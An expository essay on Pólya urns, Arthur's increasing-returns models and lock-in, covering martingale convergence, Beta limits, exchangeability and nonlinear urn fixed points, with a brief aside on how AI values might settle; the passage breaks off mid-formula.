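# Pólya urns and increasing returns as models of lock-in that is certain to happen and impossible to predict

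## What it means to settle, and what it means to be predictable

A random process is a sequence of events in which chance plays some part at each step. Some random processes wander for ever, while others settle, meaning that a quantity an observer tracks gets ever closer to one value and stays near it. When a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the share of heads settles at one half, which can be predicted in advance. But many self-reinforcing processes, in which each event makes further events of the same kind more likely, can be certain to settle even though nothing known at the start shows where. The two standard examples are the Pólya urn, a scheme for drawing and returning coloured balls, and the model of competing technologies in W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Arthur, an economist, also supplied much of the vocabulary for distinguishing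 whether a process settles from whether its outcome is predictable.

### An island without a rule of the road

Arthur begins with an imaginary island where cars all arrive at about the same time. No law prescribes a side of the road, and drivers have no natural preference for either side, but they have a strong interest in choosing the same one. The more drivers keep left, the more reason the next driver has to keep left too. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

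The relevant quantity is the share of all drivers so far who chose the left. Early on it jumps about. If the first two drivers go left and the third goes right, the share runs 1, 1, 2/3. Eventually one side gets far enough ahead by luck that all later drivers follow it. If that happens when seven of the first ten drivers have gone left, the share is 97 per cent after a hundred drivers and 99.7 per cent after a thousand, and it keeps moving towards 100 per cent. With the opposite luck, it would move towards zero. Arthur offers this as casual reasoning about a rather artificial case and proves nothing about the island itself. The proof comes with his adoption model.

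Arthur suggests that some drivers' reactions, a dog running into the road, or the timing or placing of certain traffic lights could tip the balance. He calls these "small events", meaning events and conditions that lie outside the observer's knowledge and are too fine for the observer's model to capture. They need not be random in themselves. In a footnote, Arthur follows the mathematician Laplace in holding that dice become determinate to anyone with complete knowledge of the world, and concludes that randomness follows from lack of knowledge, without any need to invoke pure chance. An observer with infinitely detailed information about the island could presumably predict which side drivers would settle on.

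So whether a process is unpredictable depends on the observer as well as the process. In the abstract of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version of the model, Arthur keeps this qualification, writing that the economy's path cannot be predicted "from usual knowledge of supply and demand functions". He had argued in 1983 that more knowledge might not solve the problem, because every real model is finite, so some events always fall below its resolution, and increasing returns can amplify exactly those events. He compared this to weather forecasting, where eddies smaller than the mesh of the observing network can grow into large errors. He speculated, but did not claim to prove, that under such conditions no econometric model can predict accurately with certainty.

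### Settling with probability one

If there were a thousand such islands, alike except for their dogs and traffic lights, the share would settle on every one, at 1 on roughly five hundred and at 0 on the rest. The average across the islands would be about one half, although no island would settle there.

The word "settle" tends to obscure this distinction. Mathematicians say that a share *converges almost surely* if it approaches some limit with probability one. That limit may be the same number in every run, as with the coin, or it may be random, as on the islands, where each run approaches a limit determined by chance.

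The "almost" allows for exceptional sequences. A fair coin could land heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on for ever, and the share of heads would never settle. But all the sequences in which the share fails to approach one half together have probability zero. Arthur makes the same allowance for a market that behaves like a series of coin tosses, where only "truly extraordinary" line-ups of customers, such as twice as many of one type as of the other indefinitely, could keep the market from an even split.

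The share of heads settles even though the numbers of heads and tails do not even out. After *n* tosses the gap between the two counts is typically about the square root of *n*, so it grows from around 10 after a hundred tosses to around 100 after ten thousand. The number of tosses grows faster, so the share of heads typically misses one half by 5 percentage points after a hundred tosses and by half a point after ten thousand.

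Path dependence is a further property, and the literature has used the term loosely. Here it means that the order of early events affects where a process ends up. On the island, two early drivers who swap places in the queue may change the side on which everyone drives a century later, but reshuffling the first thousand coin tosses leaves the long-run share where it was. Puffert, in an encyclopedia of economic history, defines path dependence similarly, as the dependence of economic outcomes on the path of previous outcomes and not simply on current conditions. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had grown to cover almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns.

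The outcomes of some path-dependent processes are predictable. David (2000) made this point in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, in response to Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who wrote as if path dependence made a process unpredictable. Suppose the first toss of a coin fixes the colour of every ball that follows. The end point depends entirely on the order of the tosses, but only someone who has seen the first toss can forecast the colours that follow. The unpredictability comes from being unable to see the events that determine the outcome.

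### Arthur's definitions

Arthur wrote his four definitions for a market in which agents of two types choose, one after another, between technologies A and B. Two of them concern forecasting. Let *x*ₙ be the share of A after *n* choices. The outcome is *predictable* if the observer can construct, in advance, a forecasting sequence *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, … such that the distance |*f*ₙ − *x*ₙ| goes to zero with probability one. It is *ergodic* if, for two histories with different small events and shares *x*ₙ and *x*′ₙ, the distance |*x*ₙ − *x*′ₙ| goes to zero with probability one.

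The words "in advance" matter most. If the observer could revise the forecast while watching, every process that settles would count as predictable, because the observer could just quote the latest share. On the island, that method works well once nine drivers in ten keep left, but it is useless on the first morning.

Arthur finds that predictable and ergodic go together in each of the market regimes he studies, and a short argument shows why. If a good advance forecast exists, any two histories both end up close to the forecast and hence close to each other. Conversely, an observer facing an ergodic process could simulate one history at home and publish it as the forecast, and the real history would almost surely approach it. (Readers of David should know that he uses "ergodic" differently. For him a process is ergodic if its long-run probability distribution shakes free of its past, which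 is a weaker demand than that two histories end at the same share.)

The other two definitions deal with control and quality. The outcome is *flexible* if an arbitrarily small change in the returns to one technology, from any stage onward, can affect how many agents choose A or B at some later stage. Island driving fails this test once one side has won, because a small payment would not persuade any individual driver to switch sides and face oncoming traffic. Arthur calls the process *efficient* if, at each stage, none of the *n* variants that the first *n* agents adopted gives lower returns to either type of agent than the *n* they passed over. The variants available to them are the first *n* of A and the first *n* of B. He chose this mild standard because agents who each take the best option at hand don't in general maximise the total payoff. A process with increasing returns can fail even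 this standard. The winning side of the road therefore need not be the better one, and a historian who explains its victory by its merits may be mistaken.

### Four processes compared

Settling and predictability are independent of each other. All four combinations occur, and simple processes exhibit them.

| Process | Does the share settle? | Is it predictable? | Best forecast made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
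| Share of heads in all tosses so far of a fair coin | Yes, at 1/2 | Yes | 1/2, with an error that shrinks to nothing |
| Share of red in a Pólya urn | Yes, at a number that differs from run to run | No | None has an error that shrinks to nothing |
| Share of red in blocks of 1 red, 2 white, 4 red, 8 white and so on | No | Yes | The sequence itself, with no error at all |
| Share of heads in the last ten tosses of a fair coin | No | No | 1/2, which misses about three times in four |

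The doubling blocks show that a process can be completely predictable without ever settling. After the first white block the share of red is 1/3. The four reds raise it to 5/7, the eight whites bring it back to 1/3, and the sixteen reds raise it to 21/31. The share keeps swinging between 1/3 and a peak that falls towards 2/3, and simple arithmetic gives its value after the millionth ball. The example also shows that a running share need not settle just because each new item counts for less. The hundredth ball can move the share by at most one percentage point, and the thousandth by at most a tenth of a point, but each block is twice as long as the one before, and enough small steps in the same direction add up to a large change.

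The share of heads in the last ten tosses never settles, because each new result replaces the oldest one. Ten heads in a row turn up in about one in a thousand windows, as do ten tails, and both keep recurring. The best constant forecast is one half, which is exactly right only about 25 per cent of the time, when five of the ten tosses are heads. Yet the process is not path dependent, because after ten more tosses none of the current results remain in the count. A share can be unpredictable because early events have a lasting influence, as in the urn, or because new noise never averages out, as in the ten-toss window. The two cases call for different responses. Better information about the first few draws from the urn improves a forecast of its distant future, but no record of past tosses helps forecast the ten-toss share more than nine tosses ahead.

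A process that settles is predictable exactly when its share approaches the same limit in every run, as the coin's does. If the process is predictable, the share gets closer and closer to a forecast made in advance. That forecast cannot depend on how the run turns out, so the limit must be the same in every run.

### What a forecast can be about

We can know a lot about an outcome we can't predict, whether it involves the island, the urn or a roulette wheel. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses the wheel to argue that a turbulent past does not entail an equally turbulent future, since the ball is highly unpredictable while the wheel spins but always ends in a single slot. Before the spin, a gambler at a European wheel knows that the ball will come to rest in one of 37 pockets, and that each has a probability of 1/37 if the wheel is fair, but not which pocket it will be.

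There are four separate things to know about such a process: that it settles, where it could end up, the odds of each end point, and where it will actually end up. An observer may know some of these and not others. The observer in Arthur's market can predict that one technology will take the whole market, and he can use the theory of random walks to calculate the probability that it will be A, but he "cannot predict the actual market-share outcome with any accuracy at all". Somebody who had never seen a roulette wheel might be sure that the ball will stop without knowing how many pockets there are. An insurer with many independent cases can do very well knowing only the odds, but they are much less help to someone who faces a single spin and can't repeat it.

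Value consolidation is the resolution of an AI system's conflicting or incomplete preferences into a stable, consistent set. The distinction between settling and being predictable matters here because someone could be assured that the system's values will settle without being able to list the possible end points, let alone name the actual one.

### Two meanings of lock-in

An observer who has no idea at the start which side will win knows for certain a year later. The outcome was decided at some point in between, and this is usually called "lock-in", though writers on technology and writers on the long-term future define the term differently.

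For Arthur, lock-in happens in a market once one technology is far enough ahead that agents of both types choose it. Each choice lengthens its lead, and from then on agents adopt only that technology. David generalises this to any system that enters a trapping region, a set of states it cannot leave without an outside force or shock. He also explains that the small events in "lock-in by small historical events" select which existing trap the system falls into, correcting the careless reading that they create the trap.

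*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) is about features of civilisation that might last for millions of years, and it defines lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes that have non-trivial probabilities. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also considered a definition from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), on which lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. They rejected it because it requires deciding who would make the changes and what options they have. Forethought agrees with them, and adds that the "impossible to change" definition misses rulers who could alter their society at any time but never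 will. Forethought also concedes that lock-in can't be sharply separated from other path dependence, since nothing fixes how much uncertainty is "notable".

The definition depends on what an observer knows, so it has to specify the observer. If any observer would do, values could become locked in merely because someone learned more about them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore appeal to a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations similar to ours but still treats effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, as random. A Laplacian observer, who knew everything, would never have any uncertainty to lose, so by this definition nothing would ever lock in.

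A process can settle in either sense without settling in the other. Arthur also describes a market with increasing returns in which all agents are alike. The first agent chooses the technology that pays more, which raises that technology's returns, so every later agent chooses it too. The market becomes increasingly locked in, in Arthur's sense, but there is no uncertainty to reduce because an observer could have named the winner before the first sale. In a Pólya urn, both colours continue to be drawn forever, so neither shuts out the other, but the range of shares that the urn is likely to approach narrows as the draws accumulate.

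## The Pólya urn

An experimenter puts one red ball and one white ball into an urn, draws one without looking, and returns it together with another ball of the same colour. She repeats this indefinitely. This is the simplest Pólya urn. In the general version, the urn starts with *a* red and *b* white balls, and the total *a* + *b* is called its starting weight.

F. Eggenberger and George Pólya published the scheme in 1923, with contagious disease in mind, in *Über die Statistik verketteter Vorgänge* ("On the Statistics of Linked Events"). Vacek's *Sur la loi de Polya régissant les faits corrélatifs* (1932) traces the problem to the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who had shown that the Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of rare events, fails for contagious diseases because the cases depend on one another. He built a chance scheme to reproduce that dependence, but it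 was so artificial that nobody could derive a usable law from it. Pólya's urn solved the problem. A red ball drawn can stand for a case of the disease, and the extra red ball for the added risk of another case. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, credits Markov with the first study of such an urn, in 1906.

### The first three draws

On the first draw, red and white are equally likely. If red comes up, the urn then holds two reds and a white, so the chance of a second red is 2/3, and after two reds the chance of a third is 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two reds and then a white have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The sequences red-white-red and white-red-red each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12.

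| Reds in three draws | Possible orders | Probability of each order | Total | Same count with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | RRR | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2 | RRW, RWR, WRR | 1/12 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 | RWW, WRW, WWR | 1/12 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 0 | WWW | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

After *n* draws, every number of reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely. With a coin, mixed results are more common because more orders lead to them. The urn has just as many mixed orders, but each is less likely than a run of one colour, and the two effects cancel exactly. Any particular order containing *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability of drawing *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. After a hundred draws, a hundred reds and fifty reds each have probability 1/101, whereas the chance of a fair coin landing heads a hundred times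 in a row is less than one in 10³⁰.

DREAM's French teaching notes, *UrnesPolya Analyse didactique* (2022), warn that the flat result can trouble students who have already met the normal and Poisson distributions. Simulations are consistent with it. When Mailler simulated a thousand of these urns for 500 steps each, the shares of red spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Why the share settles

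A flat distribution after every draw does not show that any single urn's share settles. If the experimenter emptied the urn after each draw and refilled it with a random mixture, every share could be equally likely at every stage, but the urn's share would never settle. Mailler distinguishes convergence in distribution, which describes the histogram across many urns, from almost sure convergence, a stronger property that describes the path of each urn.

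The proof that each urn settles starts from a small calculation. Take an urn with three reds and one white, so that the share of red is 3/4. With probability 3/4 the next ball is red and the share rises to 4/5. Otherwise the share falls to 3/5. The expected next share is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as the present one. For *r* reds among *N* balls the calculation is

(*r*/*N*) × (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + (1 − *r*/*N*) × *r*/(*N* + 1) = *r*/*N*.

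A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

A martingale that stays between fixed bounds converges with probability one. In the standard argument, which goes back to the mathematician Joseph Doob, a speculator trades a contract priced at the current share of red. He buys one whenever the share drops to 0.4 or below and sells it once the share reaches 0.6. Each completed round trip earns him at least 0.2. He can lose at most 0.4, on a contract he still holds when trading stops. Because the game is fair, his expected profit is zero, so 0.2 times the expected number of round trips cannot exceed 0.4. He therefore expects to complete at most two round trips, however long he trades, and the chance of infinitely many is zero. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of levels. A share that stays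 between 0 and 1 and cannot swing forever between any two levels has to converge.

The argument uses only the fairness of the game and the two bounds. It proves that the share settles, but not what value it settles on.

### Where the share settles

The distribution of the limit follows from a feature of the three-draw table, where every order with the same number of reds had the same probability. This holds for any starting balls and any number of draws. The total in the urn goes up by one each time whatever the colour, so the denominators are always *a* + *b*, *a* + *b* + 1, and so on. The numerators for the red draws are *a*, *a* + 1, *a* + 2 and so on, wherever those draws fall in the sequence, and the white numerators start likewise from *b*. The probability of one particular order with *k* reds in *n* draws is therefore

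[*a*(*a* + 1)…(*a* + *k* − 1)] × [*b*(*b* + 1)…(*b* + *n* − *k* − 1)] / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)…(*a* + *b* + *n* − 1)],

and rearranging the colours only shuffles the factors. A sequence with this property is *exchangeable*.

Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of reds and whites has the same probabilities as the tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn at random beforehand, and that the share of reds converges to that bias. If the bias has density *f*(*x*), the chance of *n* reds in a row is the average of *x*ⁿ, which is ∫ *x*ⁿ *f*(*x*) d*x*. Starting from one red and one white, the urn gives 1/2 × 2/3 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1). The flat density *f*(*x*) = 1 gives the same values for every *n*, and no other distribution between 0 and 1 does. So the limiting share of reds in a 1+1 urn is uniform, as likely to fall between 0.05 and 0.15 as between 0.45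 and 0.55.

If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* white balls, the same matching gives a density proportional to *x*^(*a*−1)(1 − *x*)^(*b*−1). This is the *Beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*). For an urn that starts with one ball of each of three or more colours, Mailler gives the corresponding result that all divisions of the urn are equally likely in the long run.

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes exchangeability as an apparent stroke of luck, and Vacek had already observed that more complicated rules for returning the balls destroy it. Exchangeability also seems to conflict with calling the urn path dependent. If the order in which the colours are drawn makes no difference to the contents of the urn, it is unclear how the order of early events can affect where the process ends up.

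The colour of each ball is itself the result of a smaller event. Pemantle constructs the urn from a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the next ball is red if the next number is no larger than the current share of red. The order of the numbers can therefore determine which colour gains the majority. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one white ball, and the first two numbers are 0.4 and 0.6. The 0.4 gives a red, which raises the share of red to 2/3, so the 0.6 also gives a red and the urn holds three reds and one white. If 0.6 comes first, it gives a white, which lowers the share of red to 1/3, so the 0.4 also gives a white and the urn holds one red and three whites.

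### How much the starting balls matter

The mean of Beta(*a*, *b*) is the starting share, *a*/(*a* + *b*), as it must be for a martingale. The spread of individual runs around that mean depends on the starting weight. The variance of the limit is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*a* + *b* + 1), where *p* is the starting share. The three urns below all start half red.

| Starting balls | Standard deviation of the limit | Range that contains the limit in 95% of runs | Draws that resolve 90% of the variance, on average |
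|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 white | 0.289 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 18 |
| 10 red, 10 white | 0.109 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 180 |
| 100 red, 100 white | 0.035 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 1,800 |

None of the three urns is predictable in Arthur's sense, since even the heaviest has a random limit. But a process can fail this strict test and still be easy to forecast closely enough for many purposes. A forecast of one half will usually be within four percentage points of the 100+100 urn's limit, while the same forecast for a 1+1 urn will miss by 25 percentage points on average.

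The urn's long-run behaviour depends on its starting weight relative to the size of each step. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the limit as Beta(*a*/Δ, *b*/Δ) for an urn that starts with *a* balls of one colour and *b* of the other and gains Δ balls of the drawn colour each time. Starting with ten reds and ten whites and adding ten balls per draw therefore gives the same uniform limit as starting with one of each and adding one. If an urn starts with one red and one white but gains a thousand balls per draw, the first draw leaves it at 1,001 to 1, and nearly all later draws repeat the first colour. Random Services' *Basic Theory*, an online probability text, covers the extreme case, in which the probability that any fixed number of draws all have the same colour approaches one as the number of added balls grows without limit. The urn then behaves almost like the process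 in which a single coin toss fixes the colour of every later ball.

How long the urn runs also matters. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, points out that describing how an urn will grow requires knowing both the initial share and the size of the initial population relative to the urn's final capacity. If the 100+100 urn stops after 200 draws, its share has a standard deviation of 0.025 across runs, compared with 0.035 in the limit. For a 1+1 urn stopped at the same point, the standard deviation is 0.287, already close to its limit.

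### How a forecast improves by watching

An urn's future draws depend only on its current contents. After *n* draws, *k* of them red, it is equivalent to a new Pólya urn that starts with *a* + *k* reds and *b* + *n* − *k* whites, so an observer who has seen these draws can replace the original forecast with Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

Suppose eight of the first ten draws from a 1+1 urn are red. The urn then holds nine red balls and three white, and the limiting share of red follows Beta(9, 3), with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12. The mean is below the observed 80 per cent because the two original balls still count. White still has about a 3 per cent chance of ending up with the majority. The same ten draws from a 100+100 urn would move the mean only from 0.5 to 0.514.

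There is a simple formula for the average rate of learning. Write *M* for the starting weight, *V* for the original variance of the limit, and *R* for the average variance that remains after *n* draws. The draws have revealed the difference, so the share after *n* draws has variance *V* − *R* across runs. If that share is *x*, the remaining variance in that particular run is *x*(1 − *x*)/(*M* + *n* + 1). The average of *x*(1 − *x*) is *p*(1 − *p*) − (*V* − *R*), and *p*(1 − *p*) equals (*M* + 1)*V*. Substituting these gives *R*(*M* + *n* + 1) = *MV* + *R*, and hence

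*R* = *V* × *M*/(*M* + *n*).

For the 1+1 urn, the first draw removes a third of the variance and the first two together remove half. Eighteen draws remove 90 per cent, leaving 2/20, and removing 99 per cent takes 198 draws. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the share, falls more slowly. It drops from 0.289 to about 0.09 after eighteen draws, so a typical forecast at that stage still misses by several percentage points.

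These are averages over runs, and a surprising draw can make the forecast less precise. After two reds from a 1+1 urn, the standard deviation of the limit is 0.194, and it rises to 0.2 if the third ball is white.

According to the DREAM notes, students soon notice how decisive the first balls are for the later composition. By the Beta distribution, the first colour drawn from a 1+1 urn ends up with the long-run majority in three runs out of four, and in seven out of eight if the second draw matches the first. Early draws therefore strongly influence the majority without fixing it, and the formula for *R* contains no threshold that would date lock-in.

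### Decided by history, or fixed and hidden?

De Finetti's theorem also gives a way to simulate the urn with a coin. Someone draws a number *x* uniformly between 0 and 1, then repeatedly tosses a coin that lands red with probability *x*. Mailler shows that the resulting sequence has the same probabilities as the draws from a 1+1 urn. For example, three reds in a row have probability ∫₀¹ *x*³ d*x* = 1/4 in both cases. Random Services gives the general version, in which a Beta(*a*, *b*) bias reproduces an urn that starts with *a* reds and *b* whites.

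Suppose a long record of colours has settled near 70 per cent red. One observer says that early draws happened to favour red and later draws built on them. Another says that there was no reinforcement, only a coin with a hidden bias of 0.7. No statistical test on the record, however long, can favour either explanation, because each possible record has the same probability under both. After eight reds in ten draws, both observers should put the chance of red next at 9/12, the first by counting balls in the urn and the second by estimating an unknown bias.

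The ambiguity matters in the study of contagion, for which Pólya devised the urn. If some towns report far more cases of a disease than others, the disease may have spread from case to case within those towns, or the towns may have differed in risk all along. Vacek cautioned that data that fit Pólya's scheme may reflect only differences between series.

Rerunning the process from the same start can show whether history decided the outcome or the outcome was fixed but hidden. An urn restarted with one red and one white ball will settle at a new share, on average 0.29 away from the first result of 0.7, whereas the same biased coin, tossed again, will return to a share of 0.7. More than one rerun may be needed for a firm verdict.

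This works only if the hidden bias is part of the starting conditions. If each rerun begins with a new random draw of the bias, the coin's results will scatter exactly as the urn's do. But then the outcome is no longer fixed at the start, because drawing the bias is the first event in each history and the later events only reveal its result.

The rerun also has to start with the same contents of the urn but use new random draws. A computer that simulates the urn from the same list of random numbers will reach 0.7 every time, even though the urn has no hidden bias and the draws decided the outcome.

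When the process can't be rerun, an intervention can help distinguish a Pólya urn from a coin with a fixed bias. If the experimenter adds a thousand red balls to an urn that holds a hundred, red will dominate the later draws. The coin would keep producing reds at the same rate even if a thousand reds were added to its tally.

### No colour takes over

Pemantle notes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered the urn's random limit, and that in economic models it is often called "lock-in". The name can mislead, because one colour never drives out the other in this urn the way one side of the road does on Arthur's island. The chance that the first *n* draws from a 1+1 urn are all red is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so white is certain to appear eventually. A similar calculation applies from any later mixture. The probability that red's long-run share is exactly 0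 or 1 is zero, and only two runs in a hundred settle within one percentage point of either extreme.

In this urn, a colour with 70 per cent of the balls gets 70 per cent of the new ones on average, so its expected share stays at 70 per cent. Mailler, like many others, describes reinforcement as the rich getting richer, which here is true of the number of balls but not of the share.

The urn function gives the probability that the next ball is red when the current share of red is *x*. For the Pólya urn, this probability is *x* itself, so the expected change in the share is always zero. Every share is therefore a fixed point, but none is an attractor. If someone adds enough white balls to lower the share from 0.7 to 0.6, nothing pushes it back towards 0.7, and the process continues from 0.6. The share stays near its limit only because the urn now holds so many balls that further draws barely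 change it.

Pemantle also describes an equivalent process without draws. Two colonies, one of red cells and one of white, each start from a single cell. Every cell divides at random moments, at the same average rate, and the colours of the dividing cells, listed in order, have the same probabilities as the draws from the urn. Once the colonies are large, both grow exponentially at the same rate, so a colony whose first few cells divided early keeps its advantage as a roughly constant ratio. If red is twice as large as white by then, red's share stays near 2/3, and white neither catches up nor dies out. This requires the two rates to be exactly equal. If red cells divided even slightly faster, red's share would approach 1 in every run, and anyone who knew the rates could predict this before the first division.

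## How the feedback rule decides what can be predicted

Outside the Pólya urn, an option's chance of being chosen next can differ from its present share. A café that serves 70 per cent of a village might attract 80 per cent of newcomers because they like company, or 60 per cent because they dislike queues. In *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) let the chance of a red ball be any continuous function π(x) of the present share x. They proved that the share still settles, with probability one, at a fixed point, where π(x) = x. Whether an observer can forecast the outcome depends on how many fixed points there are and how π(x) behaves near them.

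### The push on the share

Suppose the urn holds *n* balls and the share of red is *x*. A red ball raises the share by (1 − *x*)/(*n* + 1) and a white ball lowers it by *x*/(*n* + 1), so the expected change is

(π(*x*) − *x*)/(*n* + 1).

On a graph of π against *x*, the share tends to rise where the curve lies above the diagonal and fall where it lies below. A point where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below is an attractor, because shares on both sides tend to move towards it. A point where it crosses from below to above is a *repeller*, because shares tend to move away from it. If the curve is smooth, a crossing is an attractor when the curve's slope there is below 1 and a repeller when the slope is above 1.

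The denominator makes each push weaker than the last. Under a given rule, the pushes add up to about the same total while the urn grows from 100 balls to 200 as they do while it grows from one million to two million. It is therefore useful to measure the urn's growth in doublings. An urn that starts with two balls reaches about a million after 19 doublings and about a trillion after 20 more.

The fair-game argument that worked for the Pólya urn no longer applies, because the share now tends to rise in some places and fall in others. Zhu (2009), in *Nonlinear Pólya Urn Models and Self-Organizing Processes*, and Pemantle prove convergence directly from those tendencies. Suppose π(*x*) exceeds *x* by at least 0.05 whenever *x* lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The share cannot stay in that interval forever, because upward pushes of at least 0.05/(*n* + 1) add up without limit, while the share can never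 exceed 1. It also cannot keep falling back through the interval. The random part of each step is at most 1/(*n* + 1), and the squares of these bounds have a finite sum, so the sum of the random parts converges. After some point, the random parts are therefore too small in total to move the share down across the interval against the upward push. The share then leaves the interval for good, and the same reasoning rules out every other interval without a fixed point.

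Hill and colleagues also showed that if π(*x*) always lies strictly between 0 and 1, a fixed point where the slope is below 1 has a positive chance of being the limit, and one where the slope is above 1 has no chance. An urn may start exactly on a repeller, but random draws move it off, and the drift away from the repeller then widens the gap faster than later draws can close it. If π can equal 0 or 1, an attractor may be unreachable. For example, if the next ball is certain to be red whenever red makes up at least half the urn, the share of red in an urn that starts half red can never approach zero, even if zero is an attractor.

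The curve π(*x*) may also touch the diagonal at a point *p* without crossing it. Suppose it lies above the diagonal on both sides of *p*, so that shares below *p* drift up towards it and shares above *p* drift away. In *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991), Pemantle showed that whether the share can settle at *p* depends on the ratio (π(*x*) − *x*)/(*p* − *x*) as *x* approaches *p* from below. It can if the ratio tends to a number below 1/2, but not if the ratio tends to a number above 1/2. Roughly, a ratio of *k* makes the gap between the share and *p* shrink like *n*^(−*k*), while the random movement still to come shrinks like *n*^(−1/2). If *k* is below 1/2, the gap stays larger than the remaining random movement, so the share can approach *p* without ever passing it. If *k* is above 1/2, the gap becomes so small that a random step eventually carries the share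 past *p*, and it then drifts away.

Zhu credits Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski with extending the results on stable and unstable points to urns with more than two colours. In *Non-Linear Urn Processes* (1987), the three then studied urns that gain a random number of balls at each step, and again found that fixed points of the urn function attract the shares.

### One end point, several, or a continuum

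If the curve meets the diagonal only once, the process is predictable in Arthur's sense, and the forecast is that fixed point. If the urn can reach several attractors, the process is not predictable, though an observer who knows the rule can still list the possible end points before the first draw. In the Pólya urn the curve is the diagonal itself, so every number between 0 and 1 is a possible end point.

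Positive feedback makes an urn's outcome unpredictable only if a colour's share can settle at more than one value. In *Nonlinear randomized urn models*, Laruelle and Pagès (2019) studied two-colour urns in which the chance of drawing a colour is an increasing function of its share. When the function is concave, so that each extra point of share adds less to the chance than the one before, they found a single stable equilibrium. When it is convex, the urn may have one attractor, or two with a repeller between them. If there are two, the share settles at one of them with probability one.

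### Following the majority of three

One rule shows the change from one ending to two. In Franchini's *Large deviations for generalized Pólya urns with nonbinary increments* (2025), each newcomer consults an odd number of earlier customers, follows their majority with probability *p*, and does the opposite with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the number is three, picked at random, and the same person can be picked more than once. If the share of red is *x*, all three are red with probability *x*³ and exactly two are red with probability 3*x*²(1 − *x*), so the majority is red with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Hence

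π(*x*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

An even split is always a fixed point, and the slope there is 3(2*p* − 1)/2. This exceeds 1 when *p* is above 5/6.

When red's share is 0.6, a sample of three has a red majority 64.8 per cent of the time. If newcomers follow the majority with probability 0.8, the next one chooses red with probability 0.589, which is less than 0.6, so red's share tends to fall. If they follow it with probability 0.9, the next one chooses red with probability 0.618, so red's share tends to grow. This growth is limited, because once red's share reaches 0.9, the next newcomer chooses red with probability only 0.878 and the share tends to fall.

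Franchini gives the attractors above the threshold as

(1 ± √((6*p* − 5)/(2*p* − 1)))/2.

At *p* = 0.84 the two possible final shares are 0.38 and 0.62. At *p* = 0.9 they are 0.146 and 0.854, and the minority survives because one newcomer in ten chooses against the majority in the sample. At *p* = 1 they reach 0 and 1. Raising *p* slightly past 5/6 therefore makes a predictable process unpredictable, although just above 5/6 the two shares are so close that it hardly matters which one occurs.

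The number of balls at the start has a different effect here than in a Pólya urn. A Pólya urn with 100 reds and 100 whites usually ends near one half. Under the majority rule with *p* = 0.9, the same urn is equally likely to end at a red share of 0.146 or 0.854, and so is an urn with two million evenly split balls, because an even split is a repeller. If the starting split is uneven, more balls make the outcome easier to predict. A linear approximation near one half gives red the lasting majority in about 70 per cent of runs from 11 reds and 9 whites, about 95 per cent from 110 and 90, and practically all runs from 1,100 and 900. An observer who knew the rule could predict that the last urn would end near 0.854, even though it starts at 0.55.

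### Monopoly

Under the majority rule with *p* = 0.9, both colours keep turning up. Other rules can shut one of them out altogether. Suppose each colour's weight is the square of its count, so that an urn with *r* reds and *w* whites gains a red with probability *r*²/(*r*² + *w*²). Start with one of each, and let the first draw be red. The chance that the second draw is also red is 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The chance that every later draw repeats the first colour is the product of all these fractions,

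4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × 25/26 × … = 2π/sinh π ≈ 0.544,

where π is now the ordinary circle constant. So in about 54 per cent of runs the first draw decides every draw that follows. With plain counts the same chance is zero, since a Pólya urn is certain to produce both colours.

In the remaining 46 per cent of runs the other colour appears at least once, but one colour still takes over eventually. The statistician Herman Rubin found a way to see this, which Pemantle describes. Give each colour its own alarm clock. When a colour has *k* balls and weight *f*(*k*), the wait until its next ball is random, with an exponential distribution and mean 1/*f*(*k*). The time already spent on an exponential wait has no bearing on the time left, so the probability that red's clock rings next is *f*(*r*)/(*f*(*r*) + *f*(*w*)), exactly as in the urn. A colour that starts with one ball needs an expected total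 time of

1/*f*(1) + 1/*f*(2) + 1/*f*(3) + …

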